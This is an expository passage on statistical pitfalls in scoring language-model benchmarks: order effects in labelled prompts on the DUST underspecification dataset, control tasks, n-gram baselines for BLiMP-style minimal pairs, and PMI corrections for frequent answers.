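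Over a whole dataset, the loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose L and O are independent and normally distributed across pairs, L with a mean of 1.2 nats and a standard deviation of 1, and O with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. Single comparisons are then correct 65% of the time, but the sum of the two differences is positive for 88% of pairs. If the standard deviation of O is 6, accuracy on single comparisons falls to 58%, while the sum is still positive for 88% of pairs.

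Running only one order is worse, because a strong order effect can then produce a perfect score or a score of zero. Prins and colleagues found an order effect in a control task with nonsense words, where accuracy was high when the all-nonsense sentence came first and dropped when they reversed the order.

### Additivity is an assumption

Any two differences can be split into values of L and O, so being able to calculate them does not show that the split is real. The split assumes that the labels have the same effect in both orders. If the effect is L₁ in one order and L₂ in the other, the calculation gives only their average. The results +4.2 and −1.8 could also come from labels that help by 4.2 nats in one order and hurt by 1.8 in the other, with no order effect.

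Some departure from additivity is likely, because the wording of the labels changes with the order. Also, a label in first place acts on a sentence the model has not yet seen, while one in second place acts on a near copy whose tokens are mostly close to certain already. Scoring a prompt with neutral labels, such as "This is one sentence" and "This is another sentence", with the two sentences in both orders estimates O directly. In the example, an estimate near 3 nats would support the additive account, and one near zero would count against it. The estimate is approximate because neutral labels differ from the real ones in other ways too.

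### Adding differences or averaging accuracies

Adding the differences from the two comparisons is a good way to test whether a model associates a label with the right kind of sentence. Sentence order is irrelevant to that question, and its effect has opposite signs in the two comparisons, so it cancels in the sum. The differences should be in log-probability because perplexities are exponentials, so the less predictable prompt would dominate their sum and the order effect would not cancel.

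Averaging accuracies is suitable for measuring how often the comparison is right in the form someone will use, where a failure in one order is a real failure. Averaging is also safer across phrasings, because the unwanted effects of wording may not cancel, and one phrasing with very large differences could determine the sign of the sum. A sensible compromise is to add the differences over the two orders within each phrasing, count how many sums are positive, and average that count over phrasings. Reporting the accuracy in each order as well shows how large the order effect was.

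The same four prompts also allow a comparison that keeps the sentences in place and swaps the labels, such as A u B s against B u A s. If scoring starts after the first label, the differences in the table are +1.1 with the underspecified sentence first and +1.3 with the more specified one first. Both comparisons are now correct, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% with the same log-probabilities. The differences still sum to 2.4 nats because the matched and mismatched prompts are the same as before.

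This design can also have an order effect. If scoring includes the first label, any difference in probability between the two opening labels favors the matched prompt in one comparison and the mismatched prompt in the other. That difference is the same for every sentence pair, so it is easier to detect than a sentence-order effect that varies between pairs. If DUST did compare every matched prompt with every mismatched one, its accuracies combine results from both designs.

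### What phrasing variants protect against

A label that a model has rarely seen cannot have much effect on the probability the model assigns to the sentences that follow. L is then close to zero and accuracy over the two orders is close to 50%, as they are for a model that has learned the label but cannot tell which sentence it fits. Rewording the labels helps to distinguish these cases. It also guards against effects of wording that are unrelated to meaning, such as a label that often comes before a certain kind of sentence in the training text.

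Averaging accuracy over phrasings can hide the differences that the variants are meant to test. A model that scores 100% with two familiar labels and 50% with two unfamiliar ones averages 75%, the same as a model that scores 75% with all four. Reporting accuracy for each phrasing would distinguish these two models.

Prompt variants are useful only if they keep the same meaning, and DUST's do not quite do so. In the thesis, Wildenburg distinguishes ambiguous sentences, which have two or more readings, from underspecified ones, which need information from outside the text. "We will meet there" leaves open who "we" are and where "there" is, but it has a single reading once those are known. The 1,613 wikiHow sentences, three quarters of the dataset, are underspecified but not ambiguous by this definition. For these, the phrasing with "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives the first sentence a label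 that is, strictly speaking, false, so a model that distinguishes the two terms precisely could score poorly. All four variants also use the frame "This is a … sentence", so comparing them does not show whether the frame itself matters.

### Do more familiar prompts work better?

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on accuracy. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) had OPT-175B, a large base model from Meta, sort news articles by topic. Its accuracy was 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" They proposed that a prompt works better when its language is more familiar to the model. Training text is usually unavailable or too large to search, so they used the prompt's perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity.

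To test this, they started with 4 to 13 handwritten prompts per task and expanded them to roughly 100 or more with automatic paraphrases and translation into other languages and back. They computed each prompt's perplexity with the task input included and the answer left out, averaged over 1,000 examples. They then correlated this perplexity with the log-probability the model gave the correct answer. A negative correlation means more familiar prompts work better.

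Even within one model, OPT-175B, the pattern was common but did not hold for every task. The correlations were between −0.44 and −0.48 for translating single words into nine languages, and −0.63 on the news topics. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, the correlation was −0.15, which was not significant, and for film reviews it was positive, at +0.35.

The gain from choosing prompts this way was small. Across seven classification tasks, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average handwritten prompt by 1.8 percentage points with OPT-175B and 2.3 points with Bloom, another large model. Much of this gain came from one news task, where each model gained about ten points. In the other news task, Bloom lost 12.5 points. Gonen and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other models or for prompts that are not fluent English.

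Mutual information, like perplexity, can be used to choose a prompt's wording without knowing the right answers. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets, and for each dataset chose the one with the highest mutual information between the input and the model's answer. Mutual information is high when the model is confident about each input but does not favor the same answer for all of them. With the largest GPT-3 model, the chosen template's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the mean of the 20 templates to the best, and on three datasets the chosen template was the best of the 20. With smaller models, the correlation between mutual information and accuracy disappeared or turned negative on several tasks with only two possible answers.

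The idea behind this criterion is relevant to labelled prompts because an order effect is also a preference that persists whatever the input. But neither study used matched and mismatched prompts, so extending their results to labelled prompts is a conjecture. When picking a phrasing by its perplexity, it is better to average over the matched and mismatched versions, because picking the phrasing whose matched prompts have the lowest perplexity would favor phrasings on which the model happens to pass and so inflate the accuracy.

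### Variants are not extra observations

Running 1,000 sentence pairs through eight variants gives 8,000 outcomes, but the outcomes for one pair tend to agree. A pair whose added word makes the contrast obvious will usually be easy in every phrasing. For n pairs and m variants with accuracy p, the standard error, which measures how far the accuracy would typically vary from one sample of pairs to another, is

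√( p(1 − p)/(n × m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

where ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes of two variants on the same pair.

| Correlation between variants (ρ) | Standard error at 50%, 1,000 pairs and 8 variants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 points |
| 0.3 | 0.98 points |
| 1 | 1.58 points |

If outcomes are fully correlated across the eight variants, the variants add no information and the standard error is the same as for 1,000 observations. An accuracy of 52% is then 1.3 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence. Treating the 8,000 outcomes as independent would put it 3.6 standard errors above chance and make the evidence look strong.

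The correlation can also be negative. When the order effect exceeds the label effect for every pair, the model gets each pair right in one order and wrong in the other, so each pair and every sample of pairs scores exactly 50%. An average unusually close to 50% may therefore indicate a strong order effect, and it is little evidence of whether the model understood the labels.

In practice, one can avoid calculating ρ by averaging the outcomes for each sentence pair and computing the standard error from the spread of these n averages. Resampling whole pairs, with all their variants, gives much the same result.

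The correction matters for DUST's weaker results. GPT-2 scored 52.6% overall. Its standard error is 0.27 points if all 33,968 comparisons are independent, and 1.09 points if the 16 comparisons for each sentence pair always agree. Its lead over chance is 9.4 standard errors in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so the lead is probably real. OPT's 56.0% on type 1 comes from only 53 pairs. Wildenburg and colleagues mark it as significantly different from chance, but if the comparisons for each pair always agreed, its standard error would be 6.9 points, which is larger than its 6-point lead over chance.

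Sentence pairs can depend on each other too. In the thesis version of the dataset, the 40 underspecified sentences of type 1 came from a few templates and so used only 36 different words. A model that handles one of these sentences is likely to handle others from the same template. Resampling whole templates would account for this, though the estimate is rough when there are few templates.

A standard error computed over sentence pairs estimates how much the result might change with other sentences under the same four phrasings. It doesn't estimate the effect of a fifth phrasing, and four phrasings by the same researchers give little basis for guessing it.

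### Results from 2024

Wildenburg and colleagues tested five models released between 2019 and 2023. All were base models except Flan-T5, which was instruction-tuned. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the matched prompt had the lower perplexity.

| Model | All pairs | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 53% | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
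| OPT-13B | 55% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 76% | 65% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 85% | 79% | 73% |

The newer base models did better, and size does not explain the gap, since Mistral 7B has about half as many parameters as OPT-13B. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 stayed at chance because of its architecture. It has separate parts for processing input and generating output, and its makers fine-tuned it on a mixture of tasks, whereas the others are trained only to predict the next token.

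Because 91% of the pairs belong to type 3, the overall accuracy is close to the accuracy on that type. The higher scores of Llama 2 and Mistral on type 1 come from 53 artificial sentences with a small vocabulary, so they are less reliable than they appear in the table.

Because of the order effect, accuracies in the middle of the table can be read in two ways. An accuracy of 65% could mean that Llama 2 recognizes underspecification weakly and that order has little influence. It could equally mean that the label has a fairly reliable effect but order has a larger one, as in the example where 65% of single comparisons were correct but 88% of the sums were. The published accuracies cannot show which reading is closer to the truth, but summed differences would. The researchers' sentiment control, which averaged 75%, has the same limitation because it used the same design.

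Sentences with unclear pronouns were hard for all the models. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that most of these came from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which may have been in the models' training text, giving the original sentences lower perplexity than their rewritten counterparts. That explains only part of the difficulty, because memorization pulls accuracy towards 50% but not below it. A memorized sentence is more probable whether its label is right or wrong, so it favors the matched prompt in one order and the mismatched prompt in the other.

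These figures are out of date. Prins and colleagues tested four later base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and a newer Mistral) on 2,097 of the DUST pairs. They report high accuracy, averaged over the eight combinations of phrasing and order. Even small models no longer seem to have difficulty recognizing which sentence is underspecified when a prompt names the distinction.

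### Sentences that were not minimal pairs

The published dataset omits the fourth type in Egg's classification, sentences with homonyms such as "bank", which can mean the edge of a river or a financial institution. To cover it, Wildenburg and colleagues took 980 Wikipedia sentences containing a word from a list of 100 homonyms. They paired each with a random sentence that contained none of the homonyms and ran the labelled prompts as before, and all the models did poorly.

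The researchers attribute this to the pairs not being minimal. A sentence without a listed homonym is not necessarily more fully specified than one with it, since it may contain an unexplained "they" or not say when something happened. The labels treated as correct may therefore have been wrong for many of the pairs.

The pairs were also badly matched in length. According to the thesis, the homonym sentences averaged 24.7 words and their partners 19.4, compared with 14.1 and 14.6 for type 3. Because the second sentence was no longer a near copy of the first, it contributed its full surprisal to the score. A label effect of about one nat then had to be detected against the surprisal of two long, unrelated sentences, and any influence of the first sentence's topic on the probability of the second could outweigh it.

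The thesis version of DUST had 3,226 pairs, including these 980 and another 123 built the same way around words such as "here", "tomorrow" and "you". The published dataset leaves out both groups and has 2,123 pairs.

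## Control tasks: sentiment and nonsense words

A model that scores 53% on DUST may be unable to recognize underspecified sentences, or an order effect or unfamiliar label may be hiding its ability. Researchers distinguish these cases with control tasks, which have known answers and use the same design as the main test. In a positive control the effect certainly exists, so a working design must find it. Without this check, a low score on the main test means little. In a negative control there is no effect, so accuracy should be close to 50%. Any other result reveals a bias, which could also produce a high score on the main test.

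### The sentiment control in DUST

Before their main experiment, Wildenburg and colleagues ran a positive control on sentiment. They used SST-5, a set of film-review sentences that people had rated on a five-step scale, and kept those rated "very positive" or "very negative". They put one of each into matched and mismatched prompts of the form "This is a positive sentence: … This is a negative sentence: …". Averaged over presentation orders, every model gave the matched prompt lower perplexity at least 65% of the time, and the mean was 75%.

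The table lists these scores alongside the underspecification results. The last column is each model's lead over chance on underspecification divided by its lead over chance on sentiment.

| Model | Sentiment control | Underspecification | Ratio of the leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 75.3% | 52.6% | 0.1 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 82.2% | 49.9% | 0.0 |
| OPT-13B | 75.3% | 55.5% | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 | 66.3% (13B) | 65.1% (7B) | 0.9 |
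| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 73.6% | 1.0 |

Wildenburg and colleagues conclude that the design works, so the models' generally lower accuracy on underspecification probably reflects difficulty with underspecification rather than with the prompts. This interpretation is reasonable for GPT-2 and OPT, whose accuracy drops by about 23 and 20 points, respectively, between the two tasks.

Mistral scored about the same on the sentiment control (73.2%) as on underspecified sentences (73.6%), so there is no lower accuracy to explain. Suppose the labels decide some of the comparisons and the rest are decided at random with even odds. Mistral's sentiment score would then mean that the labels decided 46% of the comparisons. With the same noise, a model that recognized every underspecified sentence would also score about 73%, so Mistral's 73.6% would be as high as the design allows. A model that recognized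 half of them would score 62%. Nobody knows whether the noise is the same in the two tasks, but the usual interpretation of 74%, that the model misses a quarter of the sentences, assumes there is no noise. Llama 2 also scored about the same on both tasks, but the comparison is loose because the control used the 13-billion-parameter version and the main experiment used the 7-billion one.

### Why a pass on sentiment may not carry over

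Flan-T5 did best on the control and worst on the main test. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that its architecture limited its performance on the main test, but Flan-T5 scored 82% on sentiment with the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot be the reason.

An earlier experiment in Wildenburg's thesis makes the chance score harder to interpret. The models were shown both sentences, marked A and B, and asked which was more semantically underspecified. Flan-T5 chose correctly in 71% of pairs, against 50% for OPT and 31% for GPT-2, which often answered neither A nor B. So Flan-T5 could tell many of the sentences apart, although its results on the labelled prompts did not show this. But it may have simply picked the shorter sentence instead of recognizing underspecification. That would largely explain why it was right on 97% of the pairs in which an editor had added part of a compound,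 but on only 54% of the pairs with an unclear pronoun, where the two sentences are usually about equally long.

The review sentences also differ from DUST's because they come from different reviews and share neither wording nor length. A very positive review sentence often has several words that fit the label, while a DUST pair may differ only in "cash", so the label can affect more words in the control. The second review sentence is not a near copy of the first, so a rare sentence raises perplexity by about the same amount in either position. The control therefore leaves out copying, which is a main source of the order effect in DUST. But two long, unrelated sentences add noise of their own. The control's 75% could therefore overstate or understate what the design can detect in DUST.

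The labels also differ. "Positive" and "negative" are common words that often appear near reviews, whereas "underspecified" may never have appeared in the models' training data. Passing a control task with familiar labels therefore does not show that a model can use unfamiliar ones.

75% is a modest score for such an easy task. Few readers would confuse a very positive review with a very negative one, yet the design gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

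### A control closer to the test

A tighter control would use familiar labels and minimal pairs, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful". The sentences have the same structure, and the researcher can keep only adjective pairs that the model's tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens. The researcher then tests both presentation orders, as in DUST. The table gives invented log-probabilities, in nats, for the adjective after each label.

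| Label before the sentence | "wonderful" | "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| Negative | −6.5 | −5.5 |

This model gives "wonderful" a higher probability overall because it is the more common word. Each adjective appears once in each prompt, so this preference cancels. The adjectives contribute −4.0 − 5.5 = −9.5 to the matched prompt and −8.0 − 6.5 = −14.5 to the mismatched one, a gap of 5 nats in either order. The calculation ignores any influence of the first sentence on the second, which is present in a real model and is one of the things the control should measure. A model that has learned what the adjectives mean should score close to 100%, so a lower score would point to a problem with the design.

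This control is easier than DUST because its sentences are equal in length, whereas in DUST one sentence is usually the other plus a word or phrase. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" also differ by an added word, but still have a known answer. If a model passes with "wonderful" and "dreadful" but fails when one sentence is longer, the added word is causing the failure, not the labels.

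Weaker contrasts would show how strong an association between label and sentence has to be for the design to detect it. After "wonderful" and "dreadful", a researcher could try "good" and "poor", then "decent" and "mediocre", and note where accuracy falls towards 50%. SST-5's middle ratings would allow the same test with real reviews.

### Classifying a text by its probability

The sentiment control is closely related to an established way of using language models as classifiers. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared two ways of deciding whether a review x is positive or negative. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels after the review, P(c | x). The channel method compares the probabilities of the review after each label, P(x | c). For instance, it checks whether "A three-hour cinema master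 class" is more probable after "It was great" or after "It was terrible". Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) × P(c) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every label, and Min and colleagues assume the labels are equally common, so the predicted label is the one with the highest P(x | c).

They tested GPT-2 Large on SST-2, a two-class version of the review set, without giving it any examples. Over four wordings of the labels, the direct method averaged 63.0% accuracy and the channel method 77.1%. The worst wording gave 51.1% with the direct method and 74.8% with the channel method. Correcting the direct method for how probable each label was without the review raised its average to 80.3%, above the channel method's.

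A labelled prompt combines two of these classifications. Let x₁ be the positive review, x₂ the negative one, and c₊ and c₋ the labels. If the first sentence had no influence on the text after it, the difference in log-probability between the matched and mismatched prompts would be

[log P(x₁ | c₊) − log P(x₁ | c₋)] + [log P(x₂ | c₋) − log P(x₂ | c₊)]

Each bracket is the channel method applied to one review, so combining two should be more accurate than using one. If each bracket has the right sign 77% of the time, and the two are independent and normally distributed, their sum has the right sign about 85% of the time. GPT-2 XL, a larger model than the one Min and colleagues used, reached only 75% in the DUST control, even though the control used only the most extreme reviews. The comparison is rough because the labels were worded differently, but it suggests that putting both reviews into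 one prompt loses information.

Researchers can check this by scoring each sentence alone after each label, which takes four short prompts. Each prompt contains only one sentence, so there is no order effect. The method does not suit labels that make sense only when the other sentence is present, such as "This is its more specified counterpart."

### Nonsense words

In March 2026, Prins and colleagues published a different control, designed to check both the accuracy of the comparison and their method of tracing a difference in perplexity to single tokens. They made 250 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair consists of made-up words, such as "af doi broiz oos thag plown", and the other has a real word in one position, as in "af doi broiz day thag plown". The labels are "This sentence contains only nonsense words" and "This sentence contains a real word". They tested the same four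 small base models as on DUST.

The nonsense-word task uses minimal pairs, so the second sentence nearly repeats the first, as in DUST. Accuracy dropped when the sentence with the real word came first, which is the order effect described earlier. The task therefore gave mixed results as a positive control for accuracy. It is also less suitable than sentiment, because nobody had established beforehand that base models respond to a label about nonsense words.

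Prins and colleagues put more weight on the token-level result. The real word accounted for most of the difference in perplexity between the two prompts, even when accuracy fell, and they take this as evidence that the method works. On a stricter measure, which subtracts the contribution of a typical token, the real word's share peaked at about 0.6, where 1 would mean that it accounted for the whole difference. They attribute this to the rarity of nonsense words, which makes a model's probabilities for them low and unstable. Replacing one word disturbs the probabilities of its neighbors, which increases the total difference and reduces the real word's share.

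A simpler reason not to expect a share of 1 is that Prins and colleagues count only the real word as pivotal. The nonsense word in the same position, "oos" in the example, also moves from one label to the other when the sentences change places, so its probability should change too if the model responds to the labels at all.

A large share for the real word is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two sentences differ only at that position, so any cause of a difference in perplexity, including an order effect, is likely to act mainly there. The share could be just as large in a model that ignored the labels. Repeating the measurement with nonsense labels would show whether this is the case. If the share stayed the same, it would reflect where the sentences differ rather than how the model interprets the labels.

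### Controls that should find nothing

Meaningless labels are the most direct negative control for a labelled prompt. A researcher can replace "underspecified" and "more specified" with invented words such as "blick" and "dax" and keep everything else the same. Accuracy across both presentation orders should be about 50%. Accuracy in a single order may be far from 50%, and the difference measures the order effect, as it does with neutral labels.

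Some checks that look like negative controls test only the software. Swapping the two labels in every prompt also swaps the matched and mismatched versions, so an accuracy of 65% necessarily becomes 35%. Randomly choosing which version of each pair counts as correct gives an average accuracy of 50% with any model.

Labels from an unrelated task, such as sentiment, are more informative. If a model consistently favored the label "positive" for "Don't spend too much" and "negative" for "Don't spend too much cash", some difference between the sentences other than their degree of specification would be affecting the score.

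DUST most needs a control for length. Most of its underspecified sentences are shorter than their counterparts, and a label such as "contains little detail" may raise the probability of any short sentence. A negative control could pair the DUST sentence "Do not slurp" with "Please do not slurp", which is longer but leaves the same things unspecified. A model that recognizes underspecification should have no consistent preference about which sentence gets which label, while a model that responds to length would label the shorter one "underspecified".

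The published results give reason to run this control. Mistral scored 77.3% on pairs in which part of a compound had been added, but 53.7% on pairs with unclear pronouns, where length gives little help. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest the pronoun score is low because the models may have been familiar with the original sentences. A preference for short sentences after labels like "little detail" would also produce a low score there. The later models that Prins and colleagues tested do well on DUST overall, but pairs of unequal length dominate that accuracy, so it does not rule out such a preference.

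A model that cannot do the task serves the same purpose as a pair with no right answer. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of word sequences in its training text. In a prompt such as "This is a positive sentence: The film was wonderful", the label is too far back to affect its prediction of "wonderful". Its scores for matched and mismatched prompts can differ only through a few words near where one sentence ends and the next label begins. If it scored well above 50% on a set of labelled prompts, a model could do well on those prompts without connecting the labels to the words that make them right or wrong.

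An untrained network, with randomly initialized parameters, is an even cruder control. It gives all tokens roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 each token has a surprisal of about 10.8 nats. Its accuracy on labelled prompts should be at chance, because the matched and mismatched versions have the same tokens. When whole sentences are compared by total log-probability, the one with fewer tokens would nearly always score higher, so the network's accuracy measures how much the benchmark favours shorter sentences.

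### Simple baselines on grammatical pairs

Pairs of whole sentences have no labels to replace, so researchers use simple models to test what a benchmark's pairs require. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that many of BLiMP's pairs require little grammar. Four of its six paradigms on subject-verb agreement put the verb right next to its subject. A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text did almost as well on these four as the neural models of 2019, but it fell far below chance on the other two, where a second noun comes between subject and verb. Overall it scored about 60%. The four easy paradigms are therefore weak evidence of whether a model has learned agreement as a rule of sentence structure, and they raise its average.

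They made a second comparison with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about five million words of speech to children. They trained 5-gram models on the same text and tested all the models on Zorro, a benchmark that resembles BLiMP but uses only words such a model would have seen in training. BabyBERTa averaged 78.9%, a 5-gram model over words 63.4%, and one over parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) 57.6%. These averages don't show that at least one of the 5-gram models, which only count short sequences, beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 paradigms.

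Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote a simple rule for each paradigm that made no reference to sentence structure. For one Zorro paradigm, the rule was "choose the sentence whose third-last word is 'the'", and for another it was "choose the sentence that contains 'more' or 'fewer'". The rules scored 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, and solved 14 paradigms in each perfectly. Their BLiMP score is higher than GPT-2's 81.5% and not far below the 88.6% of individual people. It is also higher than the scores of six models in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024), including versions of Llama-3, Mixtral and Qwen2. Those models scored between 77.1% and 82.5% using total log-probability.

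People wrote the rules with the test pairs in front of them, one rule per paradigm, so the 84.4% is not directly comparable to a language model's score. Training on ordinary text does not reward a model for learning that the third-last word should be "the". The rules show that it is possible to pass the benchmark without knowing grammar. The 5-gram results are more direct evidence of whether language models do pass it that way, because the 5-gram models learned from text.

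The weakness comes from BLiMP's templates, which give all 1,000 pairs in a paradigm the same structure. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend using LI-Adger instead, a collection of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight handwritten sentences for each. They sorted it into 2,391 minimal pairs, on which all the models were further from human performance than on BLiMP. A trigram model, which looks back only two words, still matched the BabyBERTa models when the score corrected for word frequency and sentence length.

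The eight sentences of each type differ only in vocabulary, so the collection also shows how much judgments vary with the words. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type, and the steadiest neural model's by 0.45. The trigram model, scored by plain log-probability, came closest to people, at 0.33. A simple baseline can therefore also do well on a measure intended to capture human-like judgment.

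Some recent benchmarks report such baselines beside their main results. *BLiMPPI* (October 2026) tests words such as "ever" and "anymore", which usually need a negation or a question. It has more than 12,000 pairs in 33 languages, mostly from natural text instead of templates. A 5-gram model averaged 63.2%, but its score varies widely between languages. The table compares the 5-gram model with the mean of 12 multilingual models in five of the languages.

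| Language | 5-gram model | Mean of 12 multilingual models |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Danish | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| English | 62.3% | 98.5% |
| Dutch | 60.2% | 88.8% |
| Czech | 52.8% | 90.3% |

The models scored about 90% in both Czech and Finnish, but the 5-gram baseline shows that the Czech result is more informative. Local word sequences give almost no help in Czech, so the score there is strong evidence that the models have learned which contexts allow these words. In Finnish, four of the 12 models scored below the baseline, and the mean of 90.9% is only slightly better than what counting word sequences can achieve.

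*BLiMPPI* also finds that the multilingual models struggle most on the pairs that the 5-gram model gets wrong. Reporting accuracy on those pairs separately is good practice, since an average can hide a large gap. For example, a model that scores 90% overall and 95% on the 63% of pairs that a 5-gram model solves scores only 81% on the rest. But the 5-gram model fails on many of these pairs because word frequency favors the incorrect sentence, so selecting pairs this way makes them harder than average. A model that has learned the rule but also responds to frequency, as all language models do, will lose accuracy there. The lower score is evidence that frequency influences the model's choices, but a score well above 50% is still evidence that something besides short word sequences also influences them.

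## Correct and incorrect continuations

Word frequency also distorts comparisons between two continuations of one context, because a common continuation can have the higher probability regardless of the context. This affects grammar tests less, since they compare forms of one word, such as "is" and "are", or words that are about equally common. Tests of meaning often compare continuations that differ more in frequency, so researchers have to separate what the context adds to a continuation's probability from how probable the continuation was anyway.

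### Scoring the continuation or the whole text

Including the shared context in a log-probability score doesn't change how two continuations rank. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, computed scores with and without the context on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the right ending for a short scene from four options. One 8-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 61.65% either way. Another, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 60.1% on whole texts and 64.1% on endings alone, although exact arithmetic would give identical results. Rounding is a likely cause, because they ran the models in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

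If the contexts differ too, the two scores measure different things. The table gives invented log-probabilities, in nats, for two continuations in three contexts.

| Context | Context itself | "was empty" after it | "shattered" after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya drank all the water. The glass | −27.0 | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| Maya dropped the glass on the stone floor. The glass | −38.0 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| The glass | −8.0 | −3.0 | −7.5 |

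Suppose a researcher keeps the word "shattered" fixed and tests which of Maya's actions makes it more probable. The word scores −4.6 after she drops the glass and −9.5 after she drinks the water, so the model passes by 4.9 nats. Scoring the whole text gives −42.6 and −36.5, and the model fails because the sentence about drinking is 11 nats more probable than the one about dropping, a difference unrelated to whether the glass broke. A comparison across contexts should therefore score only the continuation. The channel method of Min and colleagues does this by comparing the probability of the same review after two labels.

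### Correcting for frequent continuations

The more usual test holds the context fixed and compares continuations. After Maya drinks the water, the model correctly gives "was empty" a log probability 8 nats higher than "shattered". After she drops the glass, "was empty" is still 0.6 nats higher, which is incorrect. The model therefore scores 50%, the same as a model that always prefers the more common phrase, even though dropping the glass made "shattered" about 18 times as probable as it was after "The glass" alone.

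Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures that change. It subtracts the continuation's log-probability in a neutral context from its log-probability in the real one:

PMI = log P(continuation | context) − log P(continuation | neutral context)

With "The glass" as the neutral context, the scores become:

| Context | PMI of "was empty" | PMI of "shattered" |
|---|---|---|
| Maya drank all the water. The glass | +1.5 | −2.0 |
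| Maya dropped the glass on the stone floor. The glass | −1.0 | +2.9 |

Now the model chooses correctly both times. PMI is positive when the context raises the continuation's probability and negative when it lowers it.

When each continuation is correct in one context and incorrect in the other, as here, summing the raw differences across the two contexts removes the need for a neutral context. The raw differences in favor of the correct continuation are +8.0 and −0.6, which add up to 7.4 nats. The PMI differences, +3.5 and +3.9, have the same sum because each neutral score is added once and subtracted once. The preference for "was empty" cancels in the sum, just as the order effect cancels in labelled prompts. Most benchmarks have only one context per question, so PMI is the available correction for them.

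### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives one reason why a language model can assign a low probability to the correct answer to a question even if it has the knowledge to answer it. A person answering a multiple-choice question chooses among the listed options, but a language model divides its probability among all possible strings. Different wordings of the correct answer therefore compete, and only one of them is on the list. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability, because much of the probability of the right answer had gone to wordings that were not among the options.

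PMI helps because "U.S. of A." is rare in a neutral context too. Suppose its probability is 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after a neutral phrase, while the probabilities for "Canada" are 0.01 and 0.001. After the question, "Canada" is ten times as probable as "U.S. of A.", but the question raised the probability of "Canada" by a factor of 10 and that of "U.S. of A." by a factor of 100, so "U.S. of A." has the higher PMI.

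Holtzman and colleagues found that a continuation's probability with no context was a poor baseline because the estimates varied wildly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to predict document fragments without context, and many answers are very rare on the web. The researchers instead used the continuation's probability after a short phrase from the task, such as "because" for questions about causes or "the answer is:" for general questions. They call the resulting score domain conditional PMI.

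A short derivation shows what the correction removes. The probability of an answer string is the probability of its meaning times the share of that meaning's probability that goes to this wording:

P(string | context) = P(meaning | context) × P(wording | meaning, context)

If a wording takes the same share of its meaning's probability in both the given context and the neutral one, that share cancels when PMI divides one probability by the other, leaving P(meaning | context) / P(meaning | neutral context). So PMI removes the penalty for an unusual wording, but it also penalizes meanings that are common in general, which is unwanted if common answers are more often right.

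### When PMI misleads

Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 13 datasets. They included a control that ignored the question and chose the answer with the highest probability after the neutral phrase. The table gives accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Chance | Neutral phrase only | Raw log-probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
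| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings of scenes) | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

On OpenBookQA, the answers that are most probable without the question are usually wrong, so discounting them raises accuracy by 25 points. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the model did much better than chance without seeing the question, and pointwise mutual information (PMI), which applies this discount, removed that advantage. Only HellaSwag's wrong endings come from GPT-2, so a model may be able to identify the right ending from the endings alone.

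A researcher who wants to know how well a model uses the scene may prefer a score that gives no credit for recognizing machine-written endings, even if its accuracy is lower. But PMI cannot separate this artifact from real knowledge of what usually happens. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) likewise found that corrections for surface form competition can have no effect or reduce accuracy, depending on the model.

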